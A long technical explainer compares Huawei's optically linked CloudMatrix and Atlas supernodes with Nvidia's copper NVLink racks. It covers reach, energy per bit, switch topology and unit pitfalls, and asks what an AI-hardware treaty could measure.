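# Huawei's optical supernodes and Nvidia's copper NVLink racks: two ways to link AI chips, and what a treaty could count

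## What a scale-up network is and why the two companies build it differently

A scale-up network connects AI accelerators, the processors used to train and run large AI models, so that each chip can directly read and write the others' memory. Software can then treat the group much like one very large computer. Nvidia, the American company that sells most of the world's accelerators, and Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that makes the Ascend series, both sell machines with these networks but build them very differently.

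Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, which went on sale in 2026, holds 72 chips in a single rack and links them with copper. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, from 2025, links 384 chips with optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light and back. It fills 16 racks, 12 for the chips and four for switches (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, 2025).

By one common measure, the two machines are about equally fast. Nvidia lists 288 petaflops for its rack, and Huawei's deputy chairman, Eric Xu, gave up to 300 for the Huawei system in his keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025). A petaflop is 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations a second, and both figures are for 16-bit numbers in the BF16 format. Per chip, that comes to 4 petaflops for Nvidia and a little under 0.8 for Huawei, or about a fifth as much. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in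 *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, compared Huawei's system with the Nvidia rack of its own year, the GB200 NVL72. They put each of Huawei's Ascend chips at a third of the speed of Nvidia's chip, and the whole system at almost double the speed of the rack.

An international agreement that limited AI hardware would have to choose what to count. A cap on the number of chips in one linked group would restrict Huawei long before Nvidia, while a cap on the link speed of each chip would restrict Nvidia long before Huawei.

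### Why engineers split a model, and which splits need fast links

A large model does not fit on one chip. DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes. A Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so three could just hold the model. DeepSeek runs it on Nvidia H800 chips, which have 80 gigabytes each, so it would take nine. That leaves little room for data from users' conversations, and training also has to store several more numbers for every parameter. Even a chip with enough memory would be far too slow on its own.

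Engineers have four main ways to divide the work, and the ways differ in how often the chips must exchange data.

In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes different examples. Once per training step, the chips must combine their results into a common correction to the parameters. Pipeline parallelism splits the model between layers, the stages that data pass through in order. One chip computes the first few layers and sends its result to the next chip, so data cross the network only at the splits.

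Tensor parallelism splits the work within a layer across several chips. Each chip computes part of the same matrix multiplication, and the chips must combine their partial results before any of them can go on. This happens in every layer, and a large model has dozens of layers.

Expert parallelism spreads the experts of a mixture-of-experts model across different chips. The experts are alternative blocks within some of the model's layers, and a small router picks a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). DeepSeek-R1 picks 8 of 256 in each such layer, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. With the experts on different chips, each token's data must travel to eight experts and back in each of these layers.

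Zuo and colleagues, most of whom work for Huawei, say that ordinary AI cluster networks suit data and pipeline parallelism, which produce modest traffic. Tensor and expert parallelism need frequent, small and fast exchanges, so many operators keep them inside a single server, typically one with eight chips.

Expert parallelism can also work over slower links. When the model generates text, DeepSeek spreads the experts over 144 H800 chips in 18 servers, connected by a 400-gigabit InfiniBand network. It alternates between two batches, so the chips compute on one while the other's data are in transit. On the CloudMatrix 384, Zuo and colleagues went further and gave each expert its own piece of silicon, 320 pieces in all. Fast links made that arrangement practical, but DeepSeek's system shows that scheduling can replace some of the hardware.

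Huawei says communication takes more than 40 percent of training time in clusters of conventional servers, according to *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report of its September 2026 keynote. Huawei also simulated a cluster of 100,000 chips and found that using groups of about 4,000 chips instead of eight-chip servers raised the useful share of the chips' speed by a factor of 2.75. The two figures are hard to reconcile. Eliminating communication that took 40 percent of the time would give a gain of only 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7. A gain of 2.75 implies that the simulated servers lost at least 64 percent of their time to communication, unless the larger groups also helped in some other way. Because this is a vendor's simulation, the direction of the result is more believable than its size.

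### Scale-up and scale-out

AI clusters usually have two networks. Tensor and expert parallelism run inside the scale-up domain, the group of chips on the fastest network. Data and pipeline parallelism can run across the scale-out network, which joins many such groups into a cluster over Ethernet or InfiniBand. Nvidia's rack scales up with NVLink, the company's own link and switch system, and scales out with InfiniBand and Ethernet. A Rubin chip has 3 terabytes a second of NVLink bandwidth, nearly seven times its 0.45 terabytes a second of scale-out bandwidth.

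Huawei calls its scale-up domain a supernode or SuperPoD. 杨 reports that the company defines this as several tightly linked physical servers that share one scheme of memory addresses, so that they behave logically as one computer. The shared addresses are a major difference from a scale-out network. A chip on a scale-out network can also fetch data from distant memory, through remote direct memory access (RDMA), but a network adapter has to copy a block of data. Inside a supernode, the distant memory is part of the chip's own address space.

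The boundary between the two networks is partly a design choice. Zuo and colleagues mention a design in which UnifiedBus, Huawei's scale-up protocol, would also carry traffic between supernodes, joining them into a single domain. Huawei instead used standard Ethernet between supernodes in the CloudMatrix 384 so that existing software would keep working. A rule that applied only to "scale-up" links would have to define them, and a maker could change which of its links met the definition.

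### Number formats

A chip's compute figure depends on the number format. BF16 uses 16 bits for each number: one for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the range, and seven for the fraction, which sets the precision. FP8 and FP4 use eight and four bits. An FP4 number can have only 16 values, so chips usually store such numbers in blocks with a shared scale, as in Nvidia's NVFP4 format. INT8 stores whole numbers in eight bits, also with a scale. Shorter numbers take up less memory and less time on the links, and a chip can process more of them each second, but they have more rounding error.

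The two machines are nearly tied only in BF16. In FP8, Nvidia lists 1,260 petaflops for the Vera Rubin rack, more than four times its BF16 figure. The Ascend 910C chips in Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 have no FP8 mode, so Zuo and colleagues use INT8. They report that each chip processes 6,688 prompt tokens a second, or 4.45 tokens a second per teraflop (a thousandth of a petaflop). This implies about 1.5 petaflops per chip and about 580 for the whole supernode, so Nvidia's rack has more than twice the peak speed with eight-bit numbers. Even this comparison overstates Huawei's speed for training, since developers rarely train large models in INT8.

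### Four traps in the units

Network engineers measure bandwidth in bits, while chip makers usually use bytes, which are eight times as large. A "400G" optical module carries 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes, a second.

Bandwidth figures also differ in whether they count one direction or both. Nvidia adds the traffic in both directions when it states NVLink speeds, while Zuo and colleagues give every bandwidth one way. For the Ascend 910C, Xu's speech implies a link speed of about 0.8 terabytes a second with both directions added, which is 0.4 terabytes, or 3.2 terabits, a second one way. A reader who confuses both bits with bytes and one-way with two-way figures can be wrong by a factor of 16.

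In this report, a chip means a package. Makers now often put two silicon dies into one package and sell it as one accelerator. The CloudMatrix 384 has 384 packages and 768 dies, and the 320 pieces of silicon that hold DeepSeek's experts are dies, so they make up 160 chips. The difference also affected a comparison Xu made in September 2025, when he said that Huawei's coming Atlas 950 SuperPoD would have 56.8 times as many processors as Nvidia's "NVL144", a name that counted dies. Nvidia now sells that machine as the Vera Rubin NVL72, and the ratio by packages is nearly 114.

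Compute figures can be dense or sparse. A dense figure counts only the operations the chip performs, while a sparse figure also counts operations the hardware would skip if many of the numbers were zeros. Nvidia's headline figure of 3,600 petaflops for the Vera Rubin rack is a sparse FP4 figure for inference (running a finished model). Its dense FP4 figure, for training, is 2,520 petaflops.

### Why Huawei joins more, weaker chips

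Xu said in the 2025 keynote that Huawei had decided to seek its breakthroughs by combining chips because "we don't have access to advanced process nodes." A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, and newer nodes pack more and faster circuits into the same area. He said research on UnifiedBus began in 2019, the year the United States began to cut Huawei off from suppliers, and he expected mainland China to lag in manufacturing for a relatively long time. China Daily quotes him as saying that American sanctions prevent Huawei from manufacturing at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, and that a single Huawei chip therefore still trails Nvidia's.

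Patel and colleagues report, however, that the vast majority of Ascend 910B and 910C chips contain dies from TSMC, which Huawei obtained through another company, Sophgo, despite the sanctions. Those dies come from an older 7-nanometre process, so the lag is real. But the machine that made Huawei's strategy famous depended less on Chinese factories than Xu's speech suggests, and later chips will be the real test of that strategy.

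Most of the physical design follows from the number of chips. Huawei's 384 chips fill 12 racks at 32 per rack, and Xu says high-bandwidth copper cable can connect at most two racks, so Huawei needed optical links. Nvidia gets similar BF16 speed from 72 chips, which fit in one rack, where copper is enough.

In 2022 Nvidia announced a system closer to Huawei's design, which linked 256 H100 chips with optical modules and two layers of switches. Patel and colleagues say it never went into production because it was too expensive, used too much power and was unreliable. Huawei accepted the same drawbacks at a larger scale. They argue that this made sense in China, which has plenty of electricity but a shortage of advanced chips, whereas Western companies tend to worry about power.

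Mixture-of-experts models were not the reason for Huawei's design, since Zuo and colleagues say that the initial design of the CloudMatrix 384 predates the wide adoption of such models. They do credit foresight for how well the design later suited them. Huawei (2026) describes the company's current approach as copper for short links and optics for long ones.

### The systems and their status

Announced figures tend to change before a machine ships. Xu's September 2025 comparison implied about 260 terabytes a second of total NVLink bandwidth for Nvidia's upcoming rack, but Nvidia now lists 216. Huawei's plans have changed more. The main systems as of early December 2026 are as follows.

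- Nvidia GB200 NVL72, 72 chips: shipped. It was on the market by April 2025, when Patel and colleagues made their comparison.
- Huawei CloudMatrix 384, 384 chips: shipped. Deliveries of the hardware, which Huawei sells as the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, began in March 2025. Huawei's count had passed 1,000 deployed systems by September 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).
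- Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72, 72 chips: shipped. The Vera Rubin generation brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of sales, as reported in November 2026 by Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.
- Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD: shipped, apparently in a smaller form than the 8,192 chips that Huawei announced in September 2025. For the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, 董 and 白 (2026), in *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施*, give 1,024 as the maximum for this generation. Huawei's cloud business opened its Ascend 950 service to overseas customers on November 30, 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).
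- Huawei Atlas 960E SuperPoD, 4,096 chips: announced in September 2026. Huawei plans to have the first version of its chip ready in the first quarter of 2027.

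## How copper and optical links carry data, and how far

At today's speeds, copper links like Nvidia's are cheaper, fail less often and use less energy than optical links like Huawei's, but they work over only a metre or two. Optical fibre can carry data for hundreds of metres.

### A bit's path over copper

Inside a chip, data travel over many slow wires side by side. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter* (Kohli and Teissier, 2026) describes hundreds of connections at about 4 gigabits a second each. A circuit board has no room for so many wires, so a circuit at the chip's edge, the SerDes (serialiser/deserialiser), merges them into far fewer fast channels, or lanes. A matching SerDes at the far end splits the data up again. The fastest lanes in current AI machines carry about 200 gigabits a second. Engineers also call them 224G lanes, a figure that allows for coding overhead,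 and the previous generation is likewise called both 100G and 112G.

At these speeds the SerDes sends one of four voltage levels at a time, a scheme called PAM4. Each level, or symbol, carries two bits, so a 200G lane sends about 106 billion symbols a second, including overhead. When the symbols alternate between high and low, the signal is a 53-gigahertz wave.

Copper weakens such a fast signal badly. High-frequency current flows mostly near the surface of a wire, which raises the resistance, and the insulation absorbs more energy as the frequency rises. The loss also compounds with length. If one metre of cable passes a tenth of the signal's power, two metres pass a hundredth. Engineers therefore measure loss in decibels (dB), which add up along the path. A loss of 10 dB leaves a tenth of the power, and 20 dB leaves a hundredth.

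Much of the loss occurs before the signal reaches the cable. Kohli and Teissier put the best current figure at 22 dB between the processor and the socket at the edge of the board, which leaves about 1/160 of the power. For links through a rack's backplane, the Ethernet standards committee allows up to 40 dB of loss from one chip to the other (IEEE 802.3, *Adopted IEEE P802.3dj Objectives*, 2024). At that limit, the receiver gets a ten-thousandth of the transmitted power.

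Copper weakens high frequencies more than low ones, so sharp pulses also spread out and overlap. The transmitter exaggerates the parts of the signal that the wire will weaken most, and a digital signal processor (DSP) in the receiving SerDes undoes much of the remaining distortion. An error-correcting code then repairs most of the symbols that the receiver still gets wrong.

This correction takes more energy than moving the data. Kohli and Teissier estimate that a passive copper link of about a metre uses 5 picojoules per bit, 4 of them in the DSP. One picojoule per bit equals one watt per terabit a second. Nvidia now lists 3 terabytes a second for a Rubin chip's NVLink, which is 12 terabits a second each way. At 5 picojoules per bit, the chip's outgoing data would take about 60 watts. At the 14.4 terabits a second each way that Nvidia first announced, it would take 72.

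### Why faster lanes need shorter cables

Kent Lusted, of the chip-design company Synopsys, chairs the IEEE group preparing the next lane speed. His *Ethernet's Response to the AI Industry* (2026) lists the nominal reach of copper cable in each Ethernet generation: 7 metres at 10 gigabits per second per lane, 5 at 25, 3 at 50, 2 at 100, and 1 to 2 at 200. The reach fell even though engineers improved signal correction at almost every step. They added an error-correcting code at 25 gigabits, a stronger one at 50, and at 200 a receiver that compares whole sequences of symbols and picks the most likely one.

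Copper's reach depends on the number of voltage levels as well as the frequency. When Ethernet went from 25 to 50 gigabits, it moved from two voltage levels to four, so the symbol rate hardly changed. The reach still dropped from 5 metres to 3, largely because four levels are closer together, so a smaller disturbance can turn one into the next. The steps to 100 and 200 gigabits kept four levels and doubled the symbol rate each time.

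Engineers have not settled how far copper will reach at 400 gigabits per lane. In *Proposed Copper Cable Objective for 400G per lane*, Kochuparambil and Weaver (2026), of the network equipment makers Cisco and Arista, asked the IEEE to aim for at least 1 metre. Bernadskiy, Carson and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics*, expect only tens of centimetres, but they work for Lightmatter, which sells optical links. A 448G lane with four signal levels would need 224 billion symbols a second. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2026), in *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book*, think the power and signal loss would probably rule out four levels, and expect a move to six or eight. The IEEE group plans to finish its standard in September 2029 (Lusted, 2026, *400 Gbps per lane Signaling Study Group Closing Report*).

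For Rubin, Nvidia got around the problem by doubling the bandwidth per wire without raising the frequency. Normally each direction of a lane has its own pair of wires. In Rubin, Patel and colleagues report, both directions share one pair, which carries 224 gigabits a second each way at the same time.

Makers can also extend copper's reach with active cables, which have small amplifier chips in their plugs. A passive cable is only wire. Semtech, which sells such chips, says in *Addressing the Copper Reach Challenge* that passive cables reach 1.5 metres at 100 gigabits per second and under 1 metre at 200, and that its amplifiers extend this to 5 and 3 metres. *Architectural Trends in Optical Interconnects for the AI Scale-Up Fabric* (Alavirad, 2026) gives about 1 metre for passive cables and 3 to 4 metres for active ones at 200 gigabits per second. Alavirad, who works for Dell, puts the amplifiers'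 power use at about half a watt per lane, or 2.5 picojoules per bit, while Semtech gives 1.1 picojoules per bit.

Another option is co-packaged copper, in which the cable starts on the chip's package and bypasses the lossy circuit board. Patel and colleagues think it could make 448G copper practical inside a rack.

### A bit's path over fibre

An optical link also starts with a SerDes. In the usual design, the electrical signal crosses 15 to 30 centimetres of circuit board or internal cable to a plug-in module at the front of the machine. As *Linear Pluggable Optics* (Ramachandra and Rezaie, 2026) describes, a DSP in the module cleans up the signal, a driver amplifies it, and a modulator uses it to vary the light from a laser. The light travels down the fibre to a second module, where a photodetector turns it into a weak current. An amplifier turns the current into a voltage, another DSP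 cleans that up, and the signal crosses a second circuit board to the receiving SerDes.

Kohli and Teissier give a loss below 0.3 dB per kilometre for single-mode fibre, so light loses less than 1 percent of its power over 100 metres. The IEEE objectives for 200-gigabit lanes are reaches of 500 metres and 2 kilometres over such fibre, compared with 1 metre over copper cable. An optical link uses its energy to convert signals between electrical and optical form at the two ends, so it needs nearly the same amount over 3 metres as over 300.

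Light takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel through each metre of fibre, so a 30-metre link adds 150 nanoseconds of delay. Bernadskiy and colleagues put the typical latency of a whole scale-up network at 100 to 250 nanoseconds.

Patel and colleagues attribute about half of a typical module's power and 20 to 30 percent of its parts cost to the DSP. A linear pluggable module has no DSP, so the SerDes in the processor or switch drives the optical parts directly and has to correct the distortion of the whole path, including both circuit boards. Alavirad counts four DSPs in a standard link and two in a linear one.

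Linear modules are still easy to swap, and they add less delay. Ramachandra and Rezaie list the drawbacks as more bit errors, shorter reach and more work for the SerDes. The module and the machine must also suit each other, which is awkward for a customer who buys them from different companies. An intermediate type uses a DSP for sending but not for receiving.

Huawei used linear modules throughout the CloudMatrix 384, as Patel and colleagues reported in 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, the links both within and between racks use these modules. They suit Huawei because it designs the machines at both ends of every link and can tune the parts together. The wider market has been slower to adopt them, partly because operators have already built their data centres around modules with DSPs.

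### From plug-in modules to co-packaged optics

The electrical path to a plug-in module is short compared with the fibre, but it causes most of the problems. Engineers can shorten the path by moving the optical parts closer to the chip.

In near-packaged optics (NPO), the optical engine, which holds the modulators and detectors, sits beside the chip package instead of at the front of the machine. This removes the front-panel socket and most of the path across the board. Definitions vary, but in the version Patel and colleagues describe, the engine has its own socket, so a technician can detach it.

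In co-packaged optics (CPO), the optical engine sits inside the chip's package, which shortens the electrical path from tens of centimetres to tens of millimetres. The optics then need no DSP, and the chip can use a smaller, simpler SerDes, which frees space along the edge of the chip, where the links have to leave it.

Repairs get harder with each move. A worker can replace a plug-in module in moments, but a fault in a co-packaged engine can disable a whole switch. Lasers fail more often than the other parts and tolerate heat poorly, so most CPO designs keep them outside the package in a plug-in unit. Yi and Wilkerson (2026), in *3D optoelectronics and co-packaged optics*, argue that whether CPO spreads will depend more on standards, heat and ease of repair than on the performance of the optical parts. Cost is also an obstacle. Patel and colleagues say the packaging costs more than the engines.

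Nvidia has so far used co-packaged optics (CPO) only between racks. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026) describes CPO in the Spectrum-6 Ethernet switch, while NVLink stays inside the rack.

Huawei has chosen near-package optics (NPO) for its scale-up network. Its Hi-ONE engine has 36 channels of 200 gigabits a second and, unusually, a built-in laser. It is unclear whether the engine is in mass production. On September 11, 2026, Huawei still described a module with these specifications as in development, according to TechNode's *Huawei showcases a 7.2Tbps near-package optics module for AI infrastructure* (2026). Six days later, the company announced that it was the first to mass-produce such an engine and that the Ascend 960 SuperPoD already used it, although the chip for that machine is not due until 2027. LiveNews.co.nz published the release as *Huawei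 Unveils the Industry’s First NPO Optical Engine with Built-in Light Source* (2026). The release gives the engine's capacity as 7.2 terabytes a second, but the 36 channels add up to 7.2 terabits.

More than 20 Chinese companies and research bodies, including Huawei, launched a shared NPO standard in July 2026, according to *Huawei joins China Mobile, Baidu to build China's first NPO optical interconnect* (Li, 2026). If the standard works, customers could buy optical engines from several suppliers, as they now do with plug-in modules.

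### Reach and energy compared

The energy figures below cover the whole link, including the SerDes at both ends. Kohli and Teissier assume 200-gigabit lanes. Bernadskiy and colleagues assume 100-gigabit lanes for the SerDes in their optical figures.

| Link | Reach at 200 gigabits per lane | Kohli and Teissier, picojoules per bit | Bernadskiy and colleagues, picojoules per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
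| Passive copper | about 1 m | 5 | about 5 |
| Plug-in module with DSP | 500 m to 2 km | 13.5 | 21 |
| Linear plug-in module | up to about 500 m | 10 | 13 |
| Near-packaged optics | hundreds of metres | no figure | no figure |
| Co-packaged optics | 500 m to 2 km | 8 | 12 |

The two sets of figures give the same order. Their agreement is some evidence that the order is right, because each team promotes a different replacement. Kohli and Teissier favour arrays of small surface-emitting lasers, and Lightmatter sells optics that sit underneath the chip. NPO should fall between linear modules and CPO, since its electrical path is shorter than a linear module's and longer than CPO's.

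The higher figure looks more accurate for modules with a DSP. Patel and colleagues cite a measurement by Meta of about 15 watts for an 800-gigabit module, which is 19 picojoules per bit before counting the SerDes. Ramachandra and Rezaie give more than 30 watts for early 1.6-terabit modules, which is also about 19 picojoules per bit. Bernadskiy and colleagues cite Nvidia's estimate that plug-in optics would have added 20 kilowatts to its first 72-chip rack, which works out to about the same energy per bit. Kohli and Teissier assume only 10 picojoules per bit for the module.

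The disagreement about CPO is instead about the SerDes. Both teams put the optical engine at about 7 picojoules per bit, but Kohli and Teissier add little more than 1 for the SerDes, while Bernadskiy and colleagues add 5. CPO therefore saves much more energy if the chip maker also switches to a smaller SerDes. Nvidia and Broadcom have kept the type they use for copper, according to Kohli and Teissier, so today's products may be closer to 12 picojoules per bit than to 8. In that case CPO uses only slightly less energy than a linear plug-in module.

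### Can copper join only two cabinets?

Xu's limit of two cabinets for copper comes from a company selling the alternative, but the reach figures allow a check.

Kochuparambil and Weaver show typical racks about 60 centimetres wide and 2 to 2.3 metres tall. Bending the cable takes up 10 to 15 centimetres at each end. A 1-metre cable, the standard for 200 gigabits per lane, reaches from the middle of a rack to its top or bottom, or to about the middle of the rack next door. At this speed, Xu's limit is right for passive cable, and linking even two cabinets is difficult. Patel and colleagues, who allow copper up to 2 metres, also put the limit at one or two racks.

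The best evidence against a 1-metre limit comes from Synopsys, which sells SerDes designs. Semiconductor Engineering's *Achieving Reliable 2m+ DAC Connectivity For AI Scale Networks* describes Synopsys's tests of passive cables from several makers at 200 gigabits per lane. At 2 metres, the error rate before correction was 100,000 times lower than the specification allows. But Synopsys used its own validation board, and a crowded rack may degrade the signal more.

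With 2-metre cables, the Ethernet figure for 100 gigabits per lane, the limit rises slightly to three cabinets. If the switches sit halfway up a rack, a cable to the top of the next rack has to go 60 centimetres across and about 1 metre up, which comes to 1.9 metres with the bends. The switch rack can therefore serve a full rack of chips on each side.

Active cables reach further than passive ones. By the same geometry, 3-metre cables at 200 gigabits could join about five cabinets, and 5-metre cables at 100 gigabits about 13, if all the switches fit in the central cabinet. These are upper limits because they ignore the bulk of the cables. The amplifiers add 1.1 to 2.5 picojoules per bit to the 5 that passive copper uses, for a total of about 6 to 7.5, which is still less than any optical link in the table.

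Xu's limit is accurate for passive copper at 200 gigabits per lane but too strict for active copper. Even active copper, though, could not have linked the CloudMatrix 384 without extra signal repeaters along the way. If its 16 racks stood in one row with the four switch racks in the middle, the outermost chips would be nine rack widths, or 5.4 metres, from the farthest switches, before counting the cable's vertical runs. Huawei's later supernodes are larger.

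### What limits the size of a domain

Copper's short reach limits the size of a scale-up domain. Every chip has to sit within a metre or two of the switches, so adding chips means packing them more tightly, and the hard problems become powering and cooling a single rack. Each doubling of lane speed has tended to shorten that reach.

Distance hardly matters for optical links inside one building, so a maker can add racks until price, power or reliability stops it. Each added chip needs its own set of modules, which use energy and contain lasers that fail more often than wire. If a Rubin chip used plug-in modules with DSPs at 21 picojoules per bit, sending out its data would take about 250 watts instead of 60 at the speed Nvidia now lists, or about 300 instead of 72 at the 14.4 terabits a second that Patel and colleagues give. Huawei's linear modules use less energy, and NPO should use less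 still, so the largest practical optical domain is likely to grow as the parts improve.

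## Nvidia's copper racks, from GB200 NVL72 to Vera Rubin and Kyber

Nvidia's largest scale-up domain on the market has held 72 accelerators since the GB200 NVL72. Copper's limited reach and the number of ports on a switch chip are two reasons it is no larger. The port count also explains most of the rack's layout.

### One layer of switches

*GB200 Hardware Architecture* (Patel, Chu and Tseng, 2024) describes the GB200 NVL72 as having 18 compute trays with four Blackwell accelerators each and nine switch trays with two switch chips each. In the previous generation, Nvidia put eight H100 accelerators and four switch chips on a single circuit board and linked them with copper lines printed in the board. The NVL72 has its switches in separate trays, so it uses cables for the links.

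Each accelerator has 18 NVLink ports, one for each of the rack's 18 switch chips. Each switch chip has 72 ports, one for each accelerator, so the rack has 18 × 72 = 1,296 links, with no port left over. Nvidia gets the same total by counting nine switch trays with 144 ports each.

Any accelerator can therefore reach any other in one hop, through a single switch chip. Without switches, each accelerator would have to divide its 18 links among 71 others, so it could not connect directly to all of them. AMD and Intel still linked their accelerators directly in 2024, and Patel and colleagues say this left less bandwidth between any two accelerators.

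The layout also lets all 72 accelerators send at full speed at once. Each port carries 50 gigabytes a second each way. To send 900 gigabytes to another accelerator, an accelerator sends 50 gigabytes through each of the 18 switch chips, which takes about a second. The other 70 can do the same in pairs at the same time, because each switch chip has as many outputs as inputs. Engineers call this a non-blocking all-to-all network.

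The guarantee does not cover traffic that exceeds what the receiving accelerator can take in. If 71 accelerators all send to one, they share its 900 gigabytes a second, and each gets less than 13. Expert parallelism can produce this kind of traffic when many tokens need the same expert. Extra switches would not help, because the limit is the receiver's own bandwidth.

Switch chips can also do some arithmetic. When accelerators need the sum of their partial results, the switches can add the numbers on the way and send back one total. Nvidia calls this technique SHARP and claims that it reduces congestion in such operations by up to 50 percent in the Vera Rubin rack.

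### Where 130 terabytes a second comes from

An NVLink 5 port carries 100 gigabytes a second with both directions added, so an accelerator's 18 ports carry 1.8 terabytes a second. The rack's 72 accelerators together carry 129.6 terabytes a second, which Nvidia rounds to 130. Patel and colleagues put each switch chip at 28.8 terabits a second each way, or 7.2 terabytes both ways, so the rack's 18 switch chips also carry 129.6 terabytes a second.

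This total counts every byte twice, once as it leaves one accelerator and once as it arrives at another, so the rack can deliver at most 64.8 terabytes a second. If the domain is split into two halves of 36 accelerators, each half can send the other 36 × 0.9 = 32.4 terabytes a second. Adding both directions gives the bisection bandwidth, which is also 64.8 terabytes a second. In a non-blocking network, bisection bandwidth is always half of the aggregate. A bottleneck between parts of the network lowers it without changing the aggregate.

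### The copper spine

In the GB200 generation, each pair of wires carries one direction of a lane at 200 gigabits a second. An accelerator sends 7,200 gigabits a second and receives as many, so it needs 36 pairs out and 36 pairs in. Each NVLink cable holds one pair, so a rack of 72 accelerators contains 5,184 cables.

The cables sit in cartridges that form a spine down the rack, and the trays plug into it. The nine switch trays each have four connectors with 144 pairs apiece, which makes 576 pairs per tray and 5,184 in all. Inside each switch tray, short cables run above the circuit board from the connectors to the switch chips. Patel and colleagues explain that printed lines packed this closely would interfere with one another, and that the board would weaken the signal more than the cables do. They add that the wire is cheap and that most of the money goes on the connectors, which have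 to keep neighbouring pairs from disturbing each other.

### What a second layer of switches costs

A single layer of 72-port switch chips can join at most 72 accelerators, because each switch chip needs a port for every accelerator. A larger domain needs switch chips with more ports or a second layer of switches.

Nvidia's NVL36x2 splits the same machine across two racks, each with 36 accelerators and 18 switch chips. Every switch chip uses 36 ports for the accelerators in its own rack and the other 36 for links to the neighbouring rack. The links between the racks run over 162 active copper cables. The domain is still non-blocking, but with the same number of accelerators it needs twice as many switch chips, and a message to the other rack crosses two of them. Patel and colleagues expect the extra hop to go unnoticed in training and to matter in inference only at very high speeds for a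 single user. In July 2024 they thought most buyers would choose this version anyway, because their data centres could not power and cool the single-rack version.

Nvidia said the fifth generation of NVLink could connect up to 576 accelerators in one domain, with more than a petabyte a second of total bandwidth (576 × 1.8 terabytes = 1,037 terabytes). Patel and colleagues worked out that such a machine would probably have sixteen racks of 36 accelerators, with 288 switch chips in total. Each switch chip would have 36 ports facing the accelerators and 36 facing up. The 288 × 36 = 10,368 upward links would fill the ports of another 144 switch chips in separate racks.

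| GB200 design | Accelerators | Switch chips | Switch chips per accelerator | Most switch chips on a path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVL72 | 72 | 18 | 0.25 | 1 |
| NVL36x2 | 72 | 36 | 0.5 | 2 |
| NVL576 | 576 | 432 | 0.75 | 3 |

The links between the two layers would be too long for copper, so they would need optical modules. Patel and colleagues estimated that the extra parts would cost more than $5.6 million, or $9,700 per accelerator, before Nvidia's profit margin, and expected almost no customers to want the 576-accelerator domain. A user on Nvidia's developer forum asked how the domain would work, since one NVL72 already fills every switch port. Nvidia answered that it reviewed several layouts with customers and would publish a reference design closer to shipping.

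### The 256-accelerator design that Nvidia dropped

Nvidia had already tried to sell a two-layer optical domain, the 256-accelerator H100 system of 2022. It would have connected up to 32 servers, according to insideHPC's *NVIDIA Announces DGX H100 ‘AI Infrastructure’ Systems* (2022). *How Huawei’s CloudMatrix 384 Challenges Nvidia’s AI Supercomputers*, on besthub.dev, calls the design the DGX H100 NVL256 or "Ranger". The first layer of switches sat inside each server, and pluggable cables connected it to 18 external switch boxes. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA NVLink4 NVSwitch at Hot Chips 34* shows two switch chips in each box.

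Each H100 had 0.9 terabytes a second of NVLink 4 bandwidth, so the aggregate would have been 230 terabytes a second. That is more than the 216 Nvidia now lists for the Vera Rubin rack, which is two generations newer. This total ignores any bottleneck between the servers, so it is an upper limit on what the network could have carried.

Nvidia wrote in its technical description of the H100 that the switch system was "not currently available with H100 systems" and that it would announce availability later. The system never shipped. Patel and colleagues describe problems with its cost and power, and besthub.dev, which summarises other people's reporting, also lists the complexity of its network.

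### Why Nvidia chose copper for the NVL72

Cost and power also led Nvidia to use copper in the next generation. Patel and colleagues checked Nvidia's statement that optics would have added 20 kilowatts to each NVL72. The 72 accelerators each send 7.2 terabits a second, or 518 in total, which would take 324 optical modules of 1.6 terabits. Every optical link needs a module at each end, so the rack would need 648. At about 30 watts each, they would use 19.4 kilowatts, close to Nvidia's figure.

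The modules would also have cost about $850 each, or $550,800 per rack. At Nvidia's usual 75 percent profit margin, customers would have paid $2.2 million. Cost is therefore a weaker argument against optical modules for a company that makes its own optical parts or will accept a smaller profit. Patel and colleagues also thought that modules of this speed failed much more often than copper cables.

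Copper replaced optics only in the scale-up network, which gave the 72 accelerators in a rack a faster way to reach one another. The rack still needed optics to reach the rest of the cluster. Some investors took Nvidia's announcement to mean that its clusters would need fewer optical modules overall, but SemiAnalysis, the research firm that employs Patel and colleagues, pointed out that the NVL72 still has one scale-out port per accelerator, just as the H100 servers did.

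### Vera Rubin NVL72

The Vera Rubin NVL72 keeps the 72 accelerators, the single layer of switches and the copper spine. It doubles the number of links per accelerator from 18 to 36 and the number of switch chips per tray from two to four. Each accelerator still has one link to each of the switch chips, which now number 36.

The spine does not need more wires for this, because on Rubin both directions share a pair. The 72 pairs that served an accelerator with 36 lanes each way can serve 72 lanes each way. At 200 gigabits a second per lane, counting both directions, that gives the 3.6 terabytes a second that Nvidia first announced.

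Nvidia calls the trays cable-free, but the spine still uses cables. Nvidia says circuit boards replace the loose cables and hoses in each tray, making assembly and servicing up to 18 times faster than for Blackwell. Technicians can also replace a switch tray while the rack is running.

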